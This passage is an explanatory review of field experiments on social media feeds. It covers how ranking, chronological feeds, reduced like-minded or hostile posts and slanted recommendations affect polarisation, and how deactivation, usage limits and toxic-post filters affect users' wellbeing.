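|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
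| Opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the ranked feed. They spent 37% more time on it than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the ranked-feed group (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). Both groups were above average because the study attracted heavy users.

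The researchers found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on how far apart people were on the issues, what they knew about politics, whether they voted, or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

Three months may have been too short to change attitudes. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, so ranking continued to influence which posts those friends saw and passed on. The chronological feed changed several things at once. It contained less incivility, which might calm people down, but more politics and more untrustworthy content, which might do the opposite. These effects could have cancelled out to give a result of zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about agreeable posts in particular.

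### A third fewer like-minded posts

Nyhan and colleagues tested the effect of agreeable sources more directly over the same three months, with a final sample of 23,377 people. For a random half of participants, Facebook moved posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side down the feed, as strongly as it could without leaving some people with nearly empty feeds.

On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People with the altered feed saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. The share of posts from sources on the other political side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear politics rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%.

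The researchers had chosen eight main measures of attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, how closely people's votes and opinions of the candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 SD, so if anything people became slightly more partisan when they saw fewer like-minded posts. The researchers also found no effects in the many subgroups they checked, including people whose feeds had been the most one-sided beforehand.

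One reason may be that the experiment removed few political posts. People saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 13.5% of those were political, as in the average participant's feed, they saw only about seven fewer political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts of every kind because even a friend's holiday photo can strengthen a sense of belonging to one political side, but non-political posts are unlikely to change people's views on policies such as taxes.

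People also partly made up for the change by becoming more likely to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw, and slightly less likely to engage with any given post from the other side.

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. They acknowledge that the two might not have equal and opposite effects. For example, someone who has read thousands of posts in favour of gun rights won't forget the arguments because their feed now contains fewer of them. The experiment also couldn't measure the effects of people's previous years on Facebook, although the results didn't vary with how long they had been members.

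Other experiments from the same election had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political adverts from randomly chosen users' feeds for six weeks. Most presidential adverts went to each party's own supporters, so many of the missing adverts would have been agreeable. Removing them had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout among about 63,000 participants. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing users about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effects, even on people who had been seeing a lot of it.

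### Meta's emergency changes

Meta was changing its ranking while these experiments ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They object that Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes, which affected the ranked feed used as the comparison.

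Guess and colleagues found about 41% less untrustworthy content in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on the ordinary feed fell by around 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November, and lasted until March. The last seven weeks of Guess and colleagues' thirteen-week experiment fell within that period. Facebook's ranking may therefore have looked better than usual, and readers could have wrongly concluded that it normally protects people from misinformation.

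Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the comparison feed changed partway through the study. They add that platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the study. They don't show that Meta did so, and the disputed election gave Meta another obvious reason to change its feed.

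The criticism most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content, though how much is uncertain because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their dates only partly overlapped. It matters less for the finding that attitudes didn't change. If cutting untrustworthy content by 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes, a 24% cut probably didn't hide a large effect. But that experiment took place during the same election, on the same altered platform, so the 2020 studies can't show what an ordinary Facebook feed does in an ordinary year.

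Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Turning the algorithm on

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could run an experiment without the platform's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on whichever feed they were randomly assigned. The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it.

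About three-quarters of the participants had previously used the ranked feed, and a quarter the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm off, as in the Meta study, and of turning it on.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's opinions to the right. The table compares people who switched with people who stayed on the chronological feed.

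| Measure | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of top policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

The shift was 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. This is a small effect, but seven weeks is a short time and X is only one place where people hear about politics. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

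Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The group that turned it off was about three times as large, so a shortage of participants can't explain the difference. Affective polarisation and party loyalty didn't change in either direction.

Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only slightly higher in the ranked feed (33.0% against 32.0%). The ranked feed also contained fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%).

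### Why turning ranking off can miss its effects

Gauthier and colleagues think the results were lopsided because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts, five of which belong to conservative activists. The ranked feed shows her more of these activists, and she follows another five. If an experiment then switches her to a chronological feed, ten of the 55 accounts she follows will still belong to conservative activists. Turning ranking off would therefore make little difference to her opinions, even if the algorithm had changed them a month earlier.

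The researchers found signs of this among the 2,387 participants whose follow lists they could see. People who turned the algorithm on followed more conservative activists afterwards. In a smaller group, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't. Turning the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of account people followed.

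X used the ranked feed by default, so the participants who turned the algorithm on had previously chosen to turn it off. They were slightly older and more educated than the others. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but people who want more control over their feeds may react differently to a ranked one in ways that a survey doesn't measure.

If this explanation is right, the experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook is much weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. Facebook had been ranking posts for over a decade by 2020, so its users' friends, pages and groups already reflected years of recommendations. The explanation works less well for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because moving like-minded sources down the feed also meant that people saw fewer posts from accounts they had followed because of the algorithm. To explain that result, the algorithm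 would need to have had a lasting effect on people's attitudes as well as on which accounts they followed.

Following new accounts doesn't always change the rest of what people see. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment around the 2024 US elections in which participants watched around 70 YouTube videos by progressive-minded creators. The median participant watched almost 1,000 videos in that time, and the overall political balance of what participants watched didn't change significantly.

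### Moving hostile posts

Neither Meta's experiments nor Gauthier and colleagues' changed how people felt about the opposing party. Those feelings may be too stable for a feed to affect in a few weeks, or the experiments may have changed the wrong posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues concentrated on the posts they thought most likely to polarise people. This is the experiment on X in which moving hostile partisan posts had no significant effect on engagement.

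The researchers had a language model check each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days of recording, a browser extension changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised the number people saw by 23%.

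Afterwards, people rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated them 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, each effect is roughly 0.1 SD. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that affective polarisation in the US took about three years to grow by a similar amount.

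Both estimates only just reached statistical significance. The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the cleaner feed and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the more hostile one, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice the estimates. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted, and questions placed in the feed produced similar results. Three-quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their feeds, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

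While scrolling through the cleaner feed, people also felt less angry, by about five points out of 100, and less sad, by about four. They felt correspondingly angrier and sadder with the more hostile feed. These differences didn't show up in the survey after the experiment. The researchers measured feelings about the other party only up to the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond that.

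The experiment shows that a ranking algorithm could change how people feel about their political opponents, but it doesn't measure how much X's algorithm was already doing so. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranked and chronological feeds and found no such change, perhaps because the difference in hostility between those feeds was much smaller than a 91% cut.

### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

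The experiments on Facebook and X changed feeds that people had already built up. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead used new feeds on an imitation of YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 participants watched real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, people who already leaned one way on the issue began with a video from their own side. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. A random half were shown two from each side, while for the others, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. People saw up to five videos, spending 23 minutes on average.

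The slanted recommendations made people's viewing more one-sided. They raised the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by about 12 percentage points, and the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by six. Even with balanced recommendations, people picked videos from their own side slightly more often than chance would predict.

Opinions barely changed. Liberals didn't become significantly more liberal in any of the three experiments. Conservatives became more conservative in one, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video and got slanted recommendations also moved to the right, by 0.05. Feelings about the two parties hardly changed.

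The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that people become more extreme if each video they watch is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed about equally extreme or became more so. According to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, an account from the research group behind the study, the escalating series didn't make people more extreme. In the real recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

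Liu and colleagues argue that 23 minutes is long enough to detect persuasion, since many experiments find effects after a minute or two. In their own experiment, the choice of first video measurably affected moderates' opinions, so the videos could persuade people who hadn't made up their minds. Getting one more agreeable recommendation out of four usually made no difference to people who had already made up their minds. But 23 minutes is a short time in which to radicalise anyone, and the experiment can't rule out effects that build up over months or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

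### Subscribing to the other side's news

People who rarely encounter opposing views may have more to learn from them than from further agreement. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) tested this by inviting Facebook users to follow news outlets. Levy offered about a third of the participants, chosen at random, four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, offered others four conservative outlets, such as Fox News, and made no offer to a control group. Levy didn't pay or remind participants to read anything. A 2019 working version of the paper reports that there were 37,492 participants and that about half of those who received an offer followed at least one outlet.

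People who followed an outlet visited its website more, even if they disagreed with its politics. About two months later, affective polarisation was 0.06 SD lower among people who had followed opposing outlets than among those who had followed agreeable ones. The gap between their feelings about the two parties was about one degree smaller on a 100-degree scale. Their opinions on political issues didn't change.

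Levy suggests that people learned why their opponents think as they do but were not persuaded. For example, a conservative who reads MSNBC may still oppose stricter gun laws but come to understand why others want them. This result lends some support to Eli Pariser's hope that seeing the other side's news would make people more sympathetic. However, Piccardi and colleagues cite another large field experiment in which showing people more content from the other party increased polarisation.

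Levy's effect is small, but Nyhan and colleagues had enough participants to detect an effect of that size and didn't find one. The results may differ because Levy added articles by professional news outlets, whereas Facebook mostly replaced like-minded posts with posts from sources that had no clear political leaning.

Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from agreeable ones, even when they followed both. Since opposing news made people slightly less hostile, Levy concludes that the algorithm may have increased polarisation by showing them less of it.

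### Knowledge, opinions, feelings and norms

The results look less contradictory when sorted by what the researchers measured. A dash means that the results described here don't include that outcome.

| Change to the feed | Knowledge | Political opinions | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | No change | No change | No change |
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | No change in false beliefs | No change | No change |
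| X's algorithm turned on | – | 0.12 SD more conservative | No change |
| X's algorithm turned off | – | No change | No change |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | – | – | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| More hostile posts on X | – | – | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube | – | Mostly no change | Almost no change |
| Opposing rather than agreeable news on Facebook | – | No change | 0.06 SD less polarised |

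In another of the 2020 experiments, Facebook removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. This cut the political news in their feeds by more than half, and they ended up knowing less about current events. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) had people deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. People who gave up Facebook knew less about general news, but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online. A feed can therefore inform and misinform the same person, and a single knowledge score may hide both effects.

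Opinions on long-running issues such as gun control hardly changed in any of the experiments. The X experiment asked partly about matters in the news at the time, such as the investigations into Trump. People may have had less settled views on these, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such views are easier to change than party loyalty.

People's feelings about their political opponents changed with what they saw of them, whether that was abuse on X or journalism on Facebook. There was no sign in either case that people had switched sides.

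There is less evidence on perceived norms, meaning what people think others believe or find acceptable. In the Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues, engagement-based ranking led people to overestimate how much their own side disliked the other. But removing reshared posts on Facebook had no detectable effect on how polarised people thought the country was. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative algorithms on several platforms for six months. The algorithms had a significant effect on polarisation but not on people's estimates of how many others supported partisan violence.

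### Does agreement itself harden beliefs?

No experiment described here shows that agreeable content, simply by being agreeable, substantially hardens people's beliefs. The best tests changed little besides how much of it people saw. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced it for three months, beliefs didn't soften. Liu and colleagues increased it for 23 minutes, and beliefs hardened slightly for conservatives in one of three experiments.

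The X experiment is weak evidence that agreeable content hardens existing beliefs. The people who moved to the right were mostly Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages, but an independent who becomes more conservative has changed their mind rather than hardened an existing belief. The algorithm also showed both Democrats and Republicans more posts by activists from their own side. If agreement were enough to harden beliefs, Democrats should have moved to the left, but they didn't noticeably do so.

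Piccardi and colleagues come closest to showing harm from agreeable posts. They added hostile posts from the user's own political side, which made people colder towards the other party. Adding about 11 of these posts a day had as large an effect as moving 85 lower in the feed, though the estimates are too imprecise for a reliable comparison. But the posts were both agreeable and hostile, so the experiment can't show which quality caused the effect. To find out, researchers would have to vary both whether the posts are friendly or hostile and which side they come from. If friendly posts from people's own side also made them colder towards their opponents, agreement itself would be a cause.

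Levy's comparison has a similar limit. People who followed opposing outlets ended up less polarised than those who followed agreeable ones, but this could mean that opposing news reduced polarisation, that agreeable news increased it, or both.

### What experiments on individuals cannot detect

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they show how a different feed affects one person while the rest of society stays the same. Critics of social media often worry instead about what happens when a whole country uses ranked feeds.

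Like a platform's own A/B tests, these experiments miss any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose politicians respond to ranking by insulting their opponents more often, on television as well as online, and everyone's rating of the other party falls from 30 degrees to 25. Participants who then get a chronological feed will still hear the insults, so both groups will rate the other party at 25 and the experiment will miss the drop.

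Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties made their posts more sensational after the 2018 change to its ranking formula. If newspapers do the same with their headlines, people who have never used Facebook may read them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) stresses that social media users create and distribute content as well as consuming it, so what one person sees depends on how many others behave. Suppose a ranked feed makes a man in an experiment angrier, and he complains about immigrants to his sister, who is in the control group. Her opinions may shift too, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect on him because it compares him with people like her.

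These wider effects could be harmful or beneficial. If everyone's feed contained more opposing news, for example, partisan outlets might become less extreme to reach a broader audience, or more extreme to keep their supporters. Levy estimated that if people saw equal amounts of agreeable and opposing news on Facebook, the gap between their feelings about the two parties would shrink by 3.76 degrees, almost as much as it had grown between 1996 and 2016. But Levy warns that the estimate leaves out how everyone else would respond and extrapolates from a two-month experiment.

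Researchers could detect some of these effects by changing the feeds of whole communities at once. If every user in fifty randomly chosen towns had a chronological feed for two years, people's friends, local politicians and local newspapers would have time to adapt, but national politicians and television channels would still be responding to the rest of the country. Such an experiment would need a platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). Without it, they can use a browser extension to change feeds, but only for people who agree to install it rather than for a whole community.

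## Effects on wellbeing

How people feel could depend on whether they have an app at all, how it ranks posts, or which posts they see. People often conflate these in public arguments, though the remedies differ. Someone could delete Instagram, switch to a chronological feed or filter out insults, and researchers have tested all three. Giving up an app seems to make people slightly happier on average. Turning X's ranking on or off made no clear difference, and in a 2026 experiment people felt worse after researchers hid toxic posts from them.

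### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

The experiment in which people deactivated their accounts before the 2020 US election also measured how they felt. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Because everyone had agreed to a break, it was less likely that one group would report feeling better just because it had quit.

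Afterwards, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, people who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations (SD) better. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had left for longer would report feeling better about 52 times in 100. The improvement from leaving Instagram was 0.041 SD, which wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. For comparison, they cite a review in which the average psychological intervention improved people's emotional state by 0.27 SD.

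The benefit probably didn't come from more time offline, because phone data showed that most of the time participants saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook with other phone apps. In an exploratory analysis, the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

An earlier experiment by two of the same economists produced a similar result. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations among people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

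Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, which let Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) estimate how its arrival affected students. They found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, perhaps because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. As Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a ranking algorithm can't have caused the harm.

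### Smaller trials of cutting down

Many smaller trials have asked people to quit social media or use it less. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) combined 32 of them, with 5,544 participants, in *The effects of social media restriction*. Wellbeing improved by 0.17 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27), which they called "only weak support" for restricting use. A 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers 35 studies and puts the improvement at 0.22 SD for depression and 0.19 SD for anxiety. These effects are similar in size, but the preprint's conclusion is much more favourable because small improvements could add up across the billions of people who use social media.

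Both estimates are about three times as large as the one for leaving Facebook in 2020. Most participants in the smaller trials were young, and young people may benefit more. But participants in such trials know whether they have cut down, and may expect to feel better. Small trials with disappointing results are also less likely to be published.

The effect of a break from social media may depend on its length. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.088 SD, which wasn't significant. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025) describes a reanalysis in which breaks of a week or more improved mental health by 0.156 SD. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that breaks of under a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD.

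Limiting social media use did not improve wellbeing in any of the newest trials. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments that Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada ran with more than 870 young adults. In three of them, the researchers asked people who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day to limit their top three apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. In the fourth, the limit was 60 minutes and people received daily reminders.

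However, hardly anyone kept to the limits. In the first three experiments, people with a limit cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day. Only 10% of the 346 who provided follow-up data stayed under 30 minutes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026). The trials therefore show that telling young adults to use social media less doesn't work, but not how using it less would affect them.

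Most of these trials took place in rich countries. Researchers have planned a much larger one, *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*, in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries would cut down on social media for two weeks.

### Turning ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to ranked or chronological feeds for seven weeks and also asked them how satisfied they were with their lives. Turning the algorithm on raised an index of low wellbeing by 0.033 SD, and turning it off raised the index by 0.010 SD. Neither change was significant.

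Based on the published p-values, the margins of error are roughly 0.07 SD for turning the algorithm on and 0.04 SD for turning it off. Switching to a chronological feed is therefore very unlikely to have helped users as much as leaving Facebook did, but turning the algorithm on could have harmed users by that much without the experiment detecting it.

Life satisfaction may also be too general a measure to detect the effects of a feed. In Milli and colleagues' study, ranked tweets affected readers' moods immediately, but in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the mood changes did not appear in the survey afterwards. Feeds can evidently change people's moods for a few minutes without changing how they feel about their lives.

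Ranking could still affect wellbeing by keeping people on an app for longer. It increased engagement on X by 0.14 SD, with no sign that people were more satisfied. The effect might be larger on TikTok, where people spend most of their time on recommended videos, but the X experiment can't show this.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether removing insults and abuse from social media feeds improves users' mental health. They studied people in the United States who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. Participants installed a browser extension that they thought might improve their social media experience. For 60% of them, the extension hid any post or comment that software predicted at least a third of people would call toxic. For some of this group, it also hid posts that treated other people as inferior or less human.

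Another 20% saw their usual feeds. For the remaining 20%, the extension hid randomly chosen posts, about as many as it hid for the main group. Comparing this group with the main one shows whether people react to losing toxic posts or to losing posts of any kind. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's earlier experiment had no such group, though a separate test found that hiding posts didn't in itself affect people's experience.

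The researchers ran the experiment twice, during the 2024 presidential campaign and in 2025. Participants answered standard questions about anxiety and depression at the start and six weeks later. The main analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, because many didn't finish the second survey or use the extension. The dropout rate was similar with and without the filter.

The filter reduced toxic posts and comments from 7.75% of what people saw to almost none. Symptoms of anxiety and depression then rose by 0.15 standard deviations (SD) compared with the control groups (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25). On the questionnaires, this was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The increase was still 0.13 SD after twelve weeks, though fewer people answered that survey.

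Hiding random posts had no significant effect on symptoms. The filter increased symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with random hiding alone. Participants with the filter were also no more likely than others to say that their experience of social media had changed. The harm therefore seems to have come from which posts were missing, not from the disruption.

The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12.1 percentage points, from 31%. That sounds more alarming than the average and may exaggerate the effect. If everyone's symptoms had risen by 0.15 SD, and symptoms followed a bell curve, the share would have risen by only about 6 points.

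### Why a cleaner feed might be lonelier

The researchers think people missed the company. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, while anger and fear of missing out didn't change significantly. When the filter hid a friend's rude post, such as one swearing about the council or picking a fight over football, it also hid what the friend was up to. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people they were close to, rather than from public figures and organisations.

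The evidence is more limited for loneliness than for symptoms. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through, so the six-week estimate comes only from the second run, with about 170 people. When they included later answers from the first run, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD.

Many of the missing posts would also have favoured their readers' political side. The researchers had a language model judge which side each toxic political post favoured, counting an attack on one party as favourable to the other. The table shows the results for Democrats and Republicans, including those who only leaned towards a party. The last column gives the estimated increase in symptoms that the filter caused among all users of each platform.

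| Platform | Favoured the reader's side | Favoured the other side | Unclear | Rise in symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 48% | 11% | 41% | 0.17 SD |
| X | 44% | 15% | 41% | 0.21 SD |
| Reddit | 37% | 9% | 55% | 0.01 SD |

On every platform, toxic posts that favoured the reader's side outnumbered those that favoured the other side by at least about three to one. Symptoms also rose among Democrats (0.19 SD) and Republicans (0.16 SD) but hardly at all among independents (0.03 SD). Committed partisans may take a stream of insults aimed at the other party as a sign that other people are on their side. But Reddit users also saw plenty of insults aimed at the other side and barely suffered when those posts disappeared. The researchers think this is because Reddit is organised around topics, so fewer of its posts come from people the reader knows.

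These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because nobody randomly assigned people to a party or a platform. The random-hiding group controlled for the number of posts hidden, but not for how interesting they were. Toxic posts attracted more attention in Beknazar-Yuzbashev's earlier work, so hiding them may simply have made the feed duller. Hiding the funniest 8% of posts from another group would help test that.

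The experiment casts serious doubt on the idea that a more pleasant feed is healthier, at least when the platform makes it pleasant by hiding posts. Moving toxic posts lower, or replacing them with friendlier posts by the same people, might not make anyone lonelier. The researchers suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users choose whether to view them, or being more lenient with posts from friends than with those from influencers. They also stress that they studied only readers. A filter that made readers slightly more anxious could still be worthwhile if it protected the targets of abuse, and the researchers cite evidence linking online hate speech to violence against minorities.

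The result also seems to conflict with the finding that people feel better after leaving Facebook, since leaving removes the toxic posts too. The two results can both be right if the other posts people stop seeing, such as holiday photos, flattering selfies and news of promotions, make them feel worse by more than the toxic posts make them feel better.

### Why people use apps they would rather not have

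People may use an app more than they want to, or only because everyone else does. Companies nonetheless often treat heavy use as a sign that people benefit, as Zuckerberg did in court.

Almost everyone in the trials with daily limits exceeded them, but this may not show poor self-control, because the researchers chose the limits and some participants may never have wanted to cut down. TikTok's own research provides more direct evidence. According to a court filing by Nebraska's attorney general, which Haidt and Rausch quote, every participant in one internal study said that managing their time was especially difficult on TikTok, and many said that it disturbed their sleep. An experiment in which people set their own limits and then tried to keep to them would measure self-control better than either the trials or TikTok's study.

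Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) studied the pressure to use social media because everyone else does. They asked US college students how much money they would want to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked how much students would want if most others on their campus gave it up too. The average fell below zero, meaning students would pay to have themselves and their classmates off the app. For each app, more than half said they would prefer a world without it.

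An invented example shows how both answers can make sense. The table gives a student's overall satisfaction out of 10.

| | Classmates stay on the app | Classmates leave |
|---|---|---|
| Student stays | 5 | 1 |
| Student leaves | 3 | 7 |

While her classmates use the app, she is better off staying (5) than leaving (3), so she would want payment to leave. But she would be happiest if everybody left (7), and would give something up to make that happen. If all her classmates feel the same way, they will all stay, and the company will see them as loyal users.

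Sunstein (2026) concludes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that many people use social media because others do, and would be better off if overall use fell. Sunstein adds that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to give it up, which may mean that many think they are wasting their time.

In the deactivation experiments, people who left Facebook while their friends stayed became slightly happier on average, whereas the table suggests they would become less happy. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, or they may value things that a question about mood doesn't measure, such as hearing about a cousin's wedding.

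People's stated regrets aren't perfectly reliable either, since they can tell a researcher that the world would be better without TikTok without giving anything up. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47% wished TikTok had never existed, 34% said the same of Instagram, and 15% of YouTube. YouTube also uses an engagement-based algorithm, so these regrets must depend on more than ranking.

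### The dispute over teenagers

The argument is fiercest over teenagers, and is partly about two different kinds of harm. One kind is direct, such as bullying and sexual harassment. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of teenagers have such experiences. Academics mostly dispute whether hours of ordinary scrolling make teenagers depressed or anxious.

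Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and the researcher Zachary Rausch argue that social media harms young people's wellbeing. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than an hour. Haidt and Rausch also cite studies of the spread of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the US, which found that young people's mental health worsened as it arrived. They add that teenagers report harm too. In a Pew survey, 25% of American girls said social media damaged their mental health and 50% said it harmed their sleep. However, 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

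Critics reply that most of this evidence is correlational. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, and fast internet brings games and pornography as well as Instagram. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, writes that time on social media predicts "basically zero" about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) calls the research behind claims of harm shaky and often contradictory.

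Part of the disagreement comes from what each side averages. A 2022 review of 226 studies by Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing in general, but Haidt and Rausch point out that it also found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 1.7% for social media use and depression. Critics can fairly call that small, but Haidt and Rausch can just as fairly reply that an average over everybody may hide a larger effect on girls who scroll for five hours a day.

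Surveys suggest that girls are more at risk than boys. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, analysed answers from over 270,000 teenagers aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as use rose. The pattern was less general among boys. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of over 11,000 American adolescents. Addiction-like use and depression seemed to reinforce each other in the mid-teens, particularly among girls, but the study found no similar cycle for anxiety.

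Trials could settle whether social media causes the harm, but all those in Burnell and colleagues' review involved college students or adults. Haidt and Rausch think the effects are probably larger during puberty, when the brain is changing quickly. That is plausible, but these trials can't confirm it. In the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), 13- to 17-year-olds reported better sleep, wellbeing and family life, but the pilots relied on interviews and weren't designed to show cause and effect.

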